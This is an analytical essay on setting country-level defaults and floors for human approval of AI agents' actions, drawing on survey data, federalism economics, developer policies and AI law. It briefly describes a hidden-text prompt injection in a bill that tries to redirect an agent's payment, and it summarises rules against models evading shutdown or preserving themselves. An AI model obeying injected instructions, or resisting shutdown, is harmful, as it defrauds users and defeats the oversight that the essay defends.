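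Not everybody in B has the same claim as the carpenter. Gabriel warns that automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave can restrict those others' freedom. The carpenter's wish for a check concerns their own livelihood. Somebody in B who never deals with foreign shops but dislikes the idea of automated business has a much weaker claim on how a shop in A is run.

A sensible compromise is to divide the decision by who bears the consequences. The shop would choose how freely its agent compares prices or drafts emails. Actions that can cost an outsider money, such as cancelling an order, would require a minimum level of human control that people on both sides could accept. This fits the philosopher John Broome's theory that a fair procedure respects each claim in proportion to its strength, which *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies to AI. But the developer would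 have to classify the agent's actions correctly, and a minimum meant to protect carpenters in B would also slow trade between two businesses in A that are both happy to do without it.

### Mistaken beliefs, unrepresentative governments and minorities

People may want to approve an agent's actions because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that a person would catch its mistakes. In the coding experiment, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a meta-analysis which found that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves outcomes. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was strongest among people who considered AI risky, so that preference could change with their view of the risks. A company might therefore conclude that it should follow the preferences people would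 have if they knew the facts.

Gabriel accepts that that idea would avoid many errors, but it means filtering the preferences people express. If the developer does the filtering, it can dismiss any preference that costs it money as a misunderstanding. Some people also want to give approval for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as wanting to be the one who spends their own money. People can also mistakenly want too little control. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel notes that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, so a public used to having no say may too readily accept an agent that doesn't ask for approval.

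A fairer approach is to give people the figures and ask them again, as organisers of deliberative polls do. If they still want to approve payments, the company can no longer attribute that preference to ignorance. The figures have to come from the right setting, though, because a check that blocks dangerous commands in programming may be poor at detecting ambiguity in a carpenter's email. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, writing about philanthropy in Fung and Gray's volume, argue that donors show disrespect when they decide what is good for people without involving them. The same complaint would apply to a developer that loosened a default for its users' own good without consulting them, and it may hold even if the developer judged correctly what was good for them.

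A government may also fail to represent its public's preferences. Competitive elections help, but they don't guarantee that a government and its public agree on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that American policy was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans, because it emphasised innovation and left much to the market. China's government does not face competitive elections, yet its policy matched Chinese respondents' preference for having public authorities in charge. Stilz argues that a group can govern itself legitimately without equal voting, as many churches and universities do, though people can usually leave a church more easily than a country.

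The reason for a government's demand also matters. Suppose an unelected government requires a state official to approve every message an agent sends. This counts as a high level of human control, but it takes control from the user and gives it to the state. A company that stays in the country has to obey the law, but it doesn't have to treat the law as evidence of what the public wants. It could run its own survey, although people may answer cautiously where criticising the government is dangerous. In Fung and Gray's summary, Terry Macdonald goes further and argues that where governments serve companies better than their own citizens, the communities those companies affect are entitled to a direct part in regulating them.

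A default that follows the majority's preferences can still hurt minorities. For someone who can barely use their hands, approving twenty steps may take longer than the task itself. Someone with early dementia may need a second person to approve large payments, a requirement most users would find insulting. Stilz argues that in democracies, small groups such as the Navajo in the US may lack the votes to defend their interests. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that when developers train AI on many people's feedback pooled into a single signal, the majority's preferences can absorb those of minorities.

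Letting anyone change the setting, which is the usual answer, works fairly well for the person who needs more autonomy, provided the floor is low enough and the setting is accessible. It works badly for the person with dementia, who may not realise that the default is dangerous, and not at all for the carpenter, who has no access to the shop's settings. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be any of these people, could reasonably want a protective default that is easy to loosen, plus a firm floor for harm to others. The drawback is that many users who don't need the protection would have to remove it in the settings.

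### Counting heads, countries or users

If all publics decide together, the result depends on how much weight each person or country gets. Suppose an agent is available in five countries, and the people within each country agree with one another.

| Country | People | Users | Preferred default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large country | 100 million | 5 million | Ask first |
| One country with many users | 40 million | 30 million | Act and report |
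| Three small countries (each) | 10 million | 3 million | Act unless stopped |

Asking first wins if every person counts equally, with 100 million of 170 million people, or 59%. Acting unless stopped wins if every country counts equally, with three countries out of five. Acting and reporting wins if only users count, with 30 million of 44 million, or 68%. Each option has an outright majority under its own count, so a runoff or another voting rule wouldn't remove the disagreement.

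Gabriel mentions a more famous problem with pooling preferences. Following the economist Kenneth Arrow, theorists have proved that every rule for combining individual rankings breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable. This problem is partly avoidable for levels of human control because they have a natural order. If everyone has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it, the median person's favourite can't lose a head-to-head vote. The hard part is deciding whose preferences to include when finding the median.

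The two ways of counting suit different views of who should decide. Counting people treats everyone equally, but it lets large populations prevail even if few of their members ever encounter an agent. Counting countries fits self-determination because it gives each public an equal say, but it can let a small share of people decide. If only 51% of people in the three small countries wanted the agent to act unless stopped, that option would still win with the support of about 9% of everyone in the five countries.

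Users are the easiest people for a company to count, because it has their accounts. But counting only users leaves out the carpenter, as well as people who would use the agent if it asked before acting. If these potential users stay away because the default is too loose, the remaining users will seem to confirm that the default is right.

Votes could also be weighted by how much the decision affects each person. Angell and Huseby discuss this in *The All Affected Principle*, along with an idea by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca in which everyone gets the same total voting power and decides how to spread it across issues. Carpenters who negotiate with foreign agents every week might use much of theirs on approval rules, while their neighbours saved it for something else. Either system would help people with a lot at stake, but to weight votes by stake, a company would have to estimate how many outsiders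 its agents deal with and how much they could lose.

Survey researchers make the same choice, sometimes without drawing attention to it. Averaging samples of about 2,000 people per country, the size Lundgren and Tallberg used, gives each country equal weight unless the researchers adjust for population. Without that adjustment, one German would count about as much as 17 Indians.

### How companies have asked the public

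OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models' behavior. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

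The 80% figure depends partly on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the company had already trained this model on human preference data. The sample overrepresented the US and excluded people who couldn't read English. About a third of participants lived in the US, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population. The exercise also provides little evidence about approval settings for agents, because participants compared written answers. The closest reported result was broad agreement with a principle about avoiding overstepping.

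OpenAI used a researcher and an automated process to turn the disagreements into proposals. Its internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that individual prompts could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI kept the final decision and did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially platform-wide ones. A minimum level of human control would probably be one of these rules, so the public would have the least influence over a setting that users cannot change themselves.

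Other developers have run similar exercises. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) reports that two Meta forums on AI chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries. It also reports that Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have 1,000 people draft a constitution for AI, a list of principles for a model to follow. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the only public exercise of that kind they could find included only US citizens. Siu, who helps run Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, considers such voluntary experiments promising but insufficient, and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage public deliberation. The lab organises several of these forums, so it would probably benefit from that policy, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, since a company that consults the public voluntarily can also ignore the results.

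OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help humanity keep control of how AI behaves. However, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give an AI system political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree. A survey can show a company that its default is unpopular in B, but it doesn't give the company a right to decide between A and B.

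OpenAI recognises that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting different values. OpenAI would then have to decide which users get which default. It could assign defaults by country, infer people's values from their behaviour or ask them directly. Participants in the American and Indian forum preferred to be asked.

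## When a common setting does better than local ones

If a company gives each country its own default, more people get the level of human control they want. But a loose setting in one country can harm people in another, as the furniture shop's agent harmed the carpenter. Economists have long studied this trade-off in federal states, where a central government can set one policy for every region or let each region choose. A standard starting point is Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem.

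*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013) quotes the theorem, which concerns goods that everyone in a region shares, such as a park or clean air. Giving each region the amount that suits its own residents best is always at least as good for people overall as giving every region the same amount, and usually better, provided that central provision saves no money and no region's choice helps or harms another. If all regions want the same amount, the two options are identical. If they want different amounts, a single amount is wrong for at least one region, and there are no savings or effects on other regions to offset the loss.

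A default resembles such a good because one value applies to everyone in the country who hasn't changed it. Where both conditions hold, the theorem supports giving each country the default its own public wants.

The theorem compares local choice only with a uniform policy, although a central authority could in principle set a different policy for each region. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why it probably wouldn't. A central agency seldom knows what people in each place want, and it faces strong political pressure to treat everyone equally. A developer has the first problem too, since existing surveys are too small to show what people in most countries want.

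Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, instead model central decisions as made by a legislature of local representatives, which may give districts different amounts while all taxpayers share the bill. Each district therefore wants more for itself at the others' expense. A bare majority may favour its own districts, or voters everywhere may elect big spenders to get a larger share for their district. Central choice can then do worse than local choice even if all the districts want the same thing. As Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), spillovers still matter, with local choice better when they are weak and central choice better when they are strong.

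### An illustration with two countries

This example uses invented numbers. Human control runs from 0, where the AI system acts entirely alone, to 1, where a person approves everything. Two countries have equal populations. The public wants a level of 0.8 in the cautious country and 0.4 in the relaxed one.

Each country's loss has two parts. The first is the squared distance between its level and the level it prefers, so a miss of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss and a miss of 0.4 adds 0.16. The second is the spillover from abroad, which is k times (1 minus the other country's level), where k measures how much harm crosses the border. If k is zero, the theorem applies and each country should have its own level.

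**Local choice.** Neither country controls the other's level, so each sets the level it prefers. The cautious country loses 0.6k from the relaxed country's looser setting, and the relaxed country loses 0.2k. The total loss is 0.8k, which is 0.16 when k is 0.2 and 0.48 when k is 0.6.

A floor f between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves the cautious country at 0.8 and raises the relaxed country to f. The total loss is (f − 0.4)² + k(1 − f) + 0.2k. Raising the floor slightly increases the relaxed country's loss by 2(f − 0.4) per unit and reduces the cautious country's loss by k per unit. The total loss is smallest when these two rates are equal, which gives f = 0.4 + k/2.

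- At k = 0.2 the floor is 0.5, and the total is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.15.
- At k = 0.6 the floor is 0.7, and the total is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.39.

If both countries must use the same level x, the total loss is (x − 0.8)² + (x − 0.4)² + 2k(1 − x). This is smallest at x = 0.6 + k/2, where 0.6 is the average of the levels the two countries want and k/2 accounts for spillovers.

- At k = 0.2 the level is 0.7, and the total is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.22.
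- At k = 0.6 the level is 0.9, and the total is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.38.

| Arrangement | Levels at k = 0.2 (cautious, relaxed) | Total loss | Levels at k = 0.6 (cautious, relaxed) | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local choice | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Best floor | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Best single level | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.38 |

Putting the best values into the formulas gives a total of 0.8k − k²/4 for the floor and 0.8k + 0.08 − k²/2 for the single level. The floor beats local choice whenever there is any spillover, because the first small step above 0.4 does the relaxed country almost no harm. The single level beats local choice once k passes 0.4, and beats the floor once k²/4 exceeds 0.08, at about k = 0.57.

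These thresholds depend on the gap between the two publics' wishes, which is 0.4 here. In this model, the single level beats local choice when k is larger than the gap, and beats the floor when k is larger than about 1.4 times the gap. If the two publics nearly agree, a common level does better even when the spillover is modest.

The single level does better at high k because the cautious country harms its neighbour too. The cautious country's level of 0.8 suits its own public but ignores the relaxed country's losses, and a floor of 0.7 doesn't change it. If harm ran only from the relaxed country to the cautious one, a floor would be ideal. A regulator could also impose the single level by raising the floor to 0.9. Crémer and Palfrey (2002), in *An Equilibrium Model of Federal Mandates*, likewise find that a high enough floor binds every district, so they all end up at the same level.

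It would be even better to raise each country's level by k/2 above the one it prefers. At k = 0.2, the levels would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the total loss would be 0.14. Federal governments can approximate this with matching grants, which top up what a region spends. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the matching rate should be higher where spillovers are larger. In the example, paying each country k per unit of human control would lead both to choose the right levels. No world government exists to make such payments, though countries could pay each other. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which regions do this and reach the efficient result without a central government, but it relies on residents moving between regions, and few people would emigrate because of an AI agent's approval prompts.

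### Who pays for a floor

A floor can lower the total loss and still leave one country worse off. At k = 0.2, the floor of 0.5 cuts the cautious country's loss from 0.12 to 0.10 and raises the relaxed country's from 0.04 to 0.05. At k = 0.6, the floor of 0.7 halves the cautious country's loss, from 0.36 to 0.18, and raises the relaxed country's from 0.12 to 0.21. The relaxed country has no reason to agree unless it gets something in return. Crémer and Palfrey find the same pattern, where the burden falls on people who want little of the good and live in districts that also want little.

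It also matters who chooses the floor. At k = 0.2, the cautious country choosing alone would pick 0.9, because it ignores the relaxed country's losses. The total loss would be 0.30, nearly twice the loss with no floor. Voting doesn't reliably prevent this. Crémer and Palfrey find that when spillovers are small, voters set the floor too high and the result is worse overall than leaving districts alone, even though a majority may gain. Their earlier paper, *Federal mandates by popular demand* (2000), found that voters choose minimum standards that are too strict even without spillovers. An international vote on human control could go wrong in the same way if most countries already met the proposed floor and gave up nothing by supporting it.

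The economic case therefore supports a common minimum just high enough to deal with harm to outsiders. *Tobin Meets Oates* offers one argument for going further. It considers people who care whether others elsewhere have enough of a good, and finds that for a relevant range of such preferences, a common minimum that regions can exceed is more efficient than the other systems it examines. This would apply if the cautious public disliked seeing foreign users with little protection, though whether that dislike should count is a moral question.

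### What happened with air pollution

Banzhaf and Chupp (2010), in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, estimated how much of the possible benefit of US air pollution policy would be lost under state and national control. If each state acted in its own interest, about 31.5% would be lost. A uniform national policy would lose only 0.2%, because differences between the states matter much less than pollution crossing state lines.

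The uniform policy also benefited from how costs rise as firms cut pollution. Banzhaf and Chupp point out that states acting alone consistently price pollution too low, while a national price is too high in some places and too low in others. When each further cut costs more than the last by a growing amount, a price that is too high does little damage because it leads firms to make only a few unnecessary cuts.

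That second advantage doesn't carry over to a floor on human control. A polluter facing too high a price can stop cutting emissions when further cuts get too expensive, but a business that must have a person approve every action has to keep getting approvals whatever they cost. If each extra approval costs more than the last, a floor that is too high could be very wasteful. The 31.5% figure is also specific to a pollutant that wind carries across state lines, and it doesn't show how large AI's spillovers are.

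### Where the model can mislead

The example assumes that more human control in one country always reduces harm in the other. This may be false if people approve dangerous actions, as most testers did in the coding experiment. If the harm abroad is the same at every level of human control, a floor achieves nothing. If human intervention increases the harm, for example because a person responds too slowly, the right choice under the model would be a ceiling.

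It also assumes that harm grows gradually as control falls. Suppose instead that any level below 0.6 causes a disaster, with a loss of 0.5 to the other country, and that levels of 0.6 or more cause no harm. Local choice then produces a total loss of 0.5. A floor of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.51, because the relaxed country gives up some of what it wants and the disaster still happens. A floor of 0.6 reduces it to 0.04, compared with 0.08 for a single level of 0.6. With a threshold like this, a floor works best, but only if it is high enough. When nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, it makes sense to leave a margin, and surveys of what people want are little help in locating the threshold.

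Small spillovers can add up when they reach many countries. A loose setting that harms nine other countries, with k at 0.05 for each, has a combined k of 0.45, more than twice the lower value in the example. But a strict country may relax its setting when others tighten theirs, which removes part of the floor's benefit. Crémer and Palfrey show that this happens when protection in one place can substitute for protection in another. According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), larger spillovers can also favour local choice when regions left alone would spend more than the centre, because neighbours share in the extra benefit.

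Separate versions also cost money, which violates the theorem's other condition. At k = 0.2, the floor beats the single level by 0.07, so everyone should get the single level if a second version costs more than that to maintain. Changing a software setting is cheap, but the developer may have to test each version, write instructions for it and train support staff.

Countries may also misreport the level they want. Suppose a regulator sets the floor by asking the relaxed country for its preferred level and adding k/2. At k = 0.6, that country can lower the floor to 0.4 by claiming to want 0.1, which raises the total loss back to 0.48. If the regulator instead sets a single level by averaging both countries' claims and adding k/2, the cautious country claims to want 1 and the relaxed country claims to want 0. The level is then 0.8 and the total loss is 0.40, only slightly worse than with honest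 answers, because the two exaggerations partly cancel out. Misreporting therefore strengthens the case for a single level when spillovers are large, but not at k = 0.2, where a single level would still do worse than no floor.

Bargaining over separate levels can also be slow. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad, 2007) models two countries that don't know each other's true interests. Letting policies differ suits local conditions better, but it creates conflict and delays agreement, so a uniform policy is sometimes more efficient. *Tying Governments' Hands* reports that setting environmental policy centrally can be better even when only each state's government knows how much damage pollution does there. For AI, a regulator could also survey the public directly, which would make it harder for a government to exaggerate.

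Finally, the example assumes everyone in a country has to live with its level. Disagreement within countries wouldn't then change the ranking, because with squared losses it adds the same amount to the loss under every arrangement. But people can change a default, so the example describes floors better than defaults.

### Sorting AI uses by spillover

Oates recommends giving a decision to the lowest level of government whose territory contains the decision's costs and benefits. The same test can sort AI uses. The table is a rough judgement based on where the harm would fall.

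| Use | Who would bear most of the harm | Spillover between countries | Arrangement the model favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting text | The user, who can read the draft before using it | Very small | Local defaults that users can change |
| Driving | Passengers and other road users nearby | Small, mainly near borders | A separate floor in each country |
| Trading | The trader, then others in connected markets | Moderate, but potentially large in a crisis | Local defaults above a floor shared by connected markets |
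| Agents that can attack computer systems abroad | Owners and users of systems anywhere | Large and possibly catastrophic | A high floor in every country |

Harm to others doesn't always justify an international rule. For example, a car set to require too little supervision can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, so drivers shouldn't choose the level themselves. But the pedestrian usually lives in the same country as the driver, and that country's legislature can weigh the pedestrian's safety against the driver's convenience. Neighbouring countries may still want to coordinate their rules for people who drive across the border.

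In trading, the form of human control matters as much as the level. Much automated trading would be impossible if a person had to approve each order, so a shared floor could instead require loss limits and a person who can halt the system. Most mistakes would cost only the firm that made them, but a wave of automatic selling could lower prices in other countries, particularly if agents there reacted by selling too. This kind of harm is more like the threshold in the disaster example than a steady spillover.

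An agent that tests its owner's network for weaknesses could mistake somebody else's server for part of that network and attack it. A common minimum that required human approval before the agent touched any outside system could prevent this, provided the approver checked the address. It would not stop a user who wanted to attack the server, because that user would approve the attack. Preventing deliberate attacks requires limits on what the agent will do for anyone. But a defensive agent that disconnects an infected computer within seconds also protects networks abroad, and waiting for approval could let the infection spread.

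Many products combine several of these uses. A writing assistant has almost no spillover when it drafts a letter, but a lot if it can send ten thousand fraudulent emails to people in other countries, so the floor should apply to particular actions, not the whole product.

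## How developers vary human control by country and what they keep fixed

Once someone has decided how much human control each country should have, the developer has to apply the right level to each user. Companies already have much of the technology for this, because they vary their agents by business customer, subscription and age. So far, the clearest differences between countries are in which agents and features are available, while differences in how often agents ask for approval are much harder to find.

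### From a user's country to an approval prompt

If the maker of the bill-paying agent wants it to ask before paying in country A and to pay unless stopped in country C, the system must first work out which country's setting applies. It can use the country the user entered when opening the account, the billing address of a payment card, or the user's internet address, which gives a rough location. For a business customer, the contract may name a country. App stores can also separate users by country. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the US, Canada's App Store did not list it (Quintet, *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*, 2026).

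Next, a policy layer, which is ordinary software outside the AI model, selects the permissions and prompts. The model can prepare a payment in either country, but in A the software won't release the money until the user approves, and in C it starts a one-day timer during which the user can stop the payment. Because the check is outside the model, it still works if the model misunderstands the task or a fraudster tricks the model.

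OpenAI already has such layers, though its published examples vary by customer, not by country. *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of OpenAI's release notes for business customers, describes a plugin that sends texts through Apple Messages. By default, the user approves the message and the recipients, and a company's administrators can turn the plugin off. In Presence, OpenAI's product for running agents inside large companies, the business customer decides what the agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. A developer could also vary such settings by country.

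OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: root rules, system rules from OpenAI, instructions from developers who build on its models, requests from users, and guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. No message can override a root rule, even if it comes from OpenAI. The system level lets OpenAI vary its rules by product or by user characteristics such as age, and it could let the company vary them by country in the same way.

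Training matters most in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the policy layer. Suppose an electricity bill contains a line of hidden text instructing the agent to send the money to a new account. In C, the software would only start the timer, and the user might be asleep until it ran out. A model that followed the Model Spec would recognise that the instruction came from a document, not the user, and would not act on it without checking. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A developer that needs to guarantee a minimum level of human control should therefore set it in the policy layer wherever software can enforce it.

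### Where the country is hard to determine

When a user from A spends a week in C, the developer could keep A's setting or switch to C's. Keeping A's setting makes the agent predictable, which matters to a user who relies on being asked. Switching may be necessary if C's law covers everyone on its territory. The developer could also apply the stricter of the two, which would add some prompts.

Changing the level of control partway through a task would be worse than any of these. The user might board a plane expecting to approve a payment and land to find that the agent had already made it. The Model Spec requires a time limit on every agreed task, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms new terms. A developer could use this rule to fix the level of control when a task starts and check the country again only when the user renews the task.

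Users can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through another country and appear to be there. This matters mostly for floors, because the people most eager to get around a floor have the strongest reason to hide their location, whereas users can change a default anyway. Payment cards and phone numbers are harder to fake, but checking them means collecting more personal data, and migrants who still use a card from home would get the wrong country's setting. For defaults, asking the user avoids most of these problems, and participants in the American and Indian forum that Meta helped to run preferred it.

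Setting the level of control is harder still for business customers. A company might sign its contract in C, employ staff in A and serve customers in B. A single company-wide policy is easy to run, but it gives some staff another country's level of control, and the customers in B may have no say in it.

When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, the model can't detect whether there is a separate end user or where that person lives, so the business has to identify the country itself. OpenAI encourages these businesses to follow the localization commitments it makes for its own consumer products, but does not require them to.

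The developer of a downloadable model has no policy layer for setting human control by country. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for teams that want to run and customise models on their own computers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Whoever runs such a model decides whether it has an approval prompt. They can also retrain it, which may weaken the rules its developer trained into it. A country that wants a minimum level of human control for these models has to impose it on the people and businesses that run them, because the developer cannot take back or change the copies they have downloaded.

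### Changing a setting, removing a feature or withholding the product

Developers can adapt an agent to a country by changing its settings there, which is called localization. They can also go further and leave out a feature or not release the product there.

| What the developer does | The bill-paying agent in country A | What users in A can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes a setting | It asks first, though it pays unless stopped in C | Choose another level in the permitted range |
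| Removes a feature | It checks bills but cannot pay them | Pay by hand |
| Withholds the product | Nobody can get it | Do without, or use another company's agent |

Removing the payment feature leaves people with more control than having the agent ask before paying, but they can't loosen that control. Most people in the surveys wanted to approve an agent's payments, which doesn't mean they wanted an agent that can't pay. Withholding the product may not increase human control, since some people who wanted it will turn to a competitor with fewer safeguards.

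OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. This is OpenAI's only published example of a localized ChatGPT, and it has little to do with approval. Examples of features that are missing or launch late in some countries are much easier to find.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Record & Replay, which lets a user demonstrate a task once on a Mac so that an agent can repeat it. The initial launch excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. Such exclusions can be temporary, as another feature, Computer History, later became available to business users in all three places, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

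OpenAI's first widely publicised agent, Operator, which could book tickets and shop through a web browser, also reached Europe late. It launched in the US in January 2025. On 21 February OpenAI extended it to Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and other countries, but not to the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, as Dataconomy reported in *OpenAI launches Operator for ChatGPT Pro in select countries* (2025). OpenAI said it was "still working on" making Operator available there, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s ‘Operator’ AI Agent Starts Rollout In Select Countries*. By 13 March people in all those places could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

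The company followed a similar pattern with Dots, personal assistants that keep working after the user closes the app. They launched on 29 September 2026 (Schock, *OpenAI Dots*, 2026). Access depended on the type of contract as well as the country. Individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland could not get Dots, while business customers had wider access (Faisal, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, 2026).

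OpenAI opened Dots to those European subscribers on 2 December 2026, but not with every feature. Only US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A Dot in Berlin can detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, but its owner can't approve the purchase through Wallet.

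*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports why OpenAI started with its most expensive personal plan. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use them. That explains the choice of plan, but not why a subscriber in Toronto could have a Dot when a subscriber in Paris could not.

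Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026 and in Canada ten days later (Blake, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, 2026). It reached the UK in late November and the EU on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). At the US launch, Quintet described an agent that buys things with the user's approval. Cole, in *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access* (2026), described one that asks permission before acting. The approval rule was therefore much the same in the US and Europe, and for nearly three months the main difference was whether people could use the agent.

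EU law is sometimes to blame for these delays. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) attributes the late European launch of Threads, Meta's rival to X, to a competition law that limited Meta's use of data from Instagram. It also describes versions of products made only for the EU. Few customers wanted one such version, Windows without Microsoft's media player.

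The evidence about agents is weaker. OpenAI left the UK and Switzerland out of the first launches of Dots and Record & Replay. Neither country is in the EU, so the EU's AI Act can't be the whole explanation. Data protection law is a better explanation, because British and Swiss rules resemble the EU's, but it doesn't easily explain why Operator reached the UK three weeks before the EU. Commercial preparation may also take time. OpenAI lined up British retailers such as Tesco for Dots, and Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) mentions local shopping and travel partners that will join Muse later.

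### What developers keep the same everywhere

OpenAI has published the most explicit limits on localization. In its own consumer products, local versions may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires OpenAI to omit information, ChatGPT is supposed to indicate in each affected answer what kind is missing and why. The Model Spec allows localization to override only guidelines, the lowest of the five levels, unless the law requires more.

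The most important rule for agents is that they must act within a scope that both the agent and the user understand. This rule is at the root level, so no country setting can remove it. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. If the agent later needs to go beyond the agreed scope, it must ask first, even if going ahead would clearly be in the user's interest.

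This rule requires a boundary but does not fix its position. OpenAI allows a product's design to set the scope, as when a programmer selects an option that applies code changes automatically. It could therefore ship an agent that asks before paying in country A and one that pays unless stopped in country C, without changing any root rule. OpenAI also warns against too many requests for confirmation, because people may start accepting them all out of habit.

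Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to avoid needless delays on long tasks, for example by keeping its choices reversible while it waits for an answer. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. For the electricity bill, OpenAI's approach would settle in advance whether the agent may pay, while Anthropic's would depend more on whether Claude saw anything risky about that payment. A business building on Claude can still add a fixed approval step in its own software.

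Microsoft has gone furthest in ranking control above usefulness. *THE Journal* reported in September 2026 that the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model that can't complete a task within the rules must fail rather than look for a way around them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes what the company intends, not how any current model behaves.

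The three companies agree most closely about shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits a model from trying to evade shutdown or preserve itself, and requires any helper agents it starts to obey a request to stop. Anthropic lets Claude object to being paused or retrained, but not resist through deception or sabotage. It ranks this restriction above Claude's other ethical commitments for the current period of AI development. Microsoft's draft requires models to accept shutdown. A country is unlikely to want a weaker rule, because without a reliable way to stop an agent, every other level of control depends on the agent's cooperation.

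Anthropic's constitution has no separate rules for each country. Claude should try to act in ways that people of many traditions and worldviews could accept. Businesses may adjust Claude's defaults within limits Anthropic sets. A business in country A could use that freedom to match local expectations about human approval, but the request would come from a paying customer, and the public of A would have no direct say.

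These rules are the same in every country, but they can change over time. OpenAI added its principles for agents only in September 2025, and it has revised the Model Spec several times since, most recently in August 2026. Its exception for legal compliance also makes it somewhat unclear what would happen if a government demanded a change to a rule that protects users. OpenAI's red lines, which apply to all uses of its models, rule out mass surveillance and undermining human autonomy, so the company would break its own commitments if it helped a government do either.

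### What the law requires

Suppose employers in Germany, South Korea and Japan all use the same AI system to rank job applicants. The duties that apply to its use can be quite different in each country.

The EU's AI Act, which applies in Germany, classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

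The recruiter must therefore be able to overrule the ranking, but Article 14 does not require the recruiter to approve every rejection. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems it covers, the oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves the developer a lot of freedom in choosing them.

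Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The 2026 date stands unless the Parliament and the member states adopt a delay and the EU publishes it in its *Official Journal*.

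South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending, health care and energy supply. Companies that provide these systems must have people manage and supervise them, and must also plan for risks, explain results where technically possible, and keep records. The Act describes human supervision in more general terms than Article 14 of the EU AI Act and leaves much of the detail to government decrees and guidelines. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

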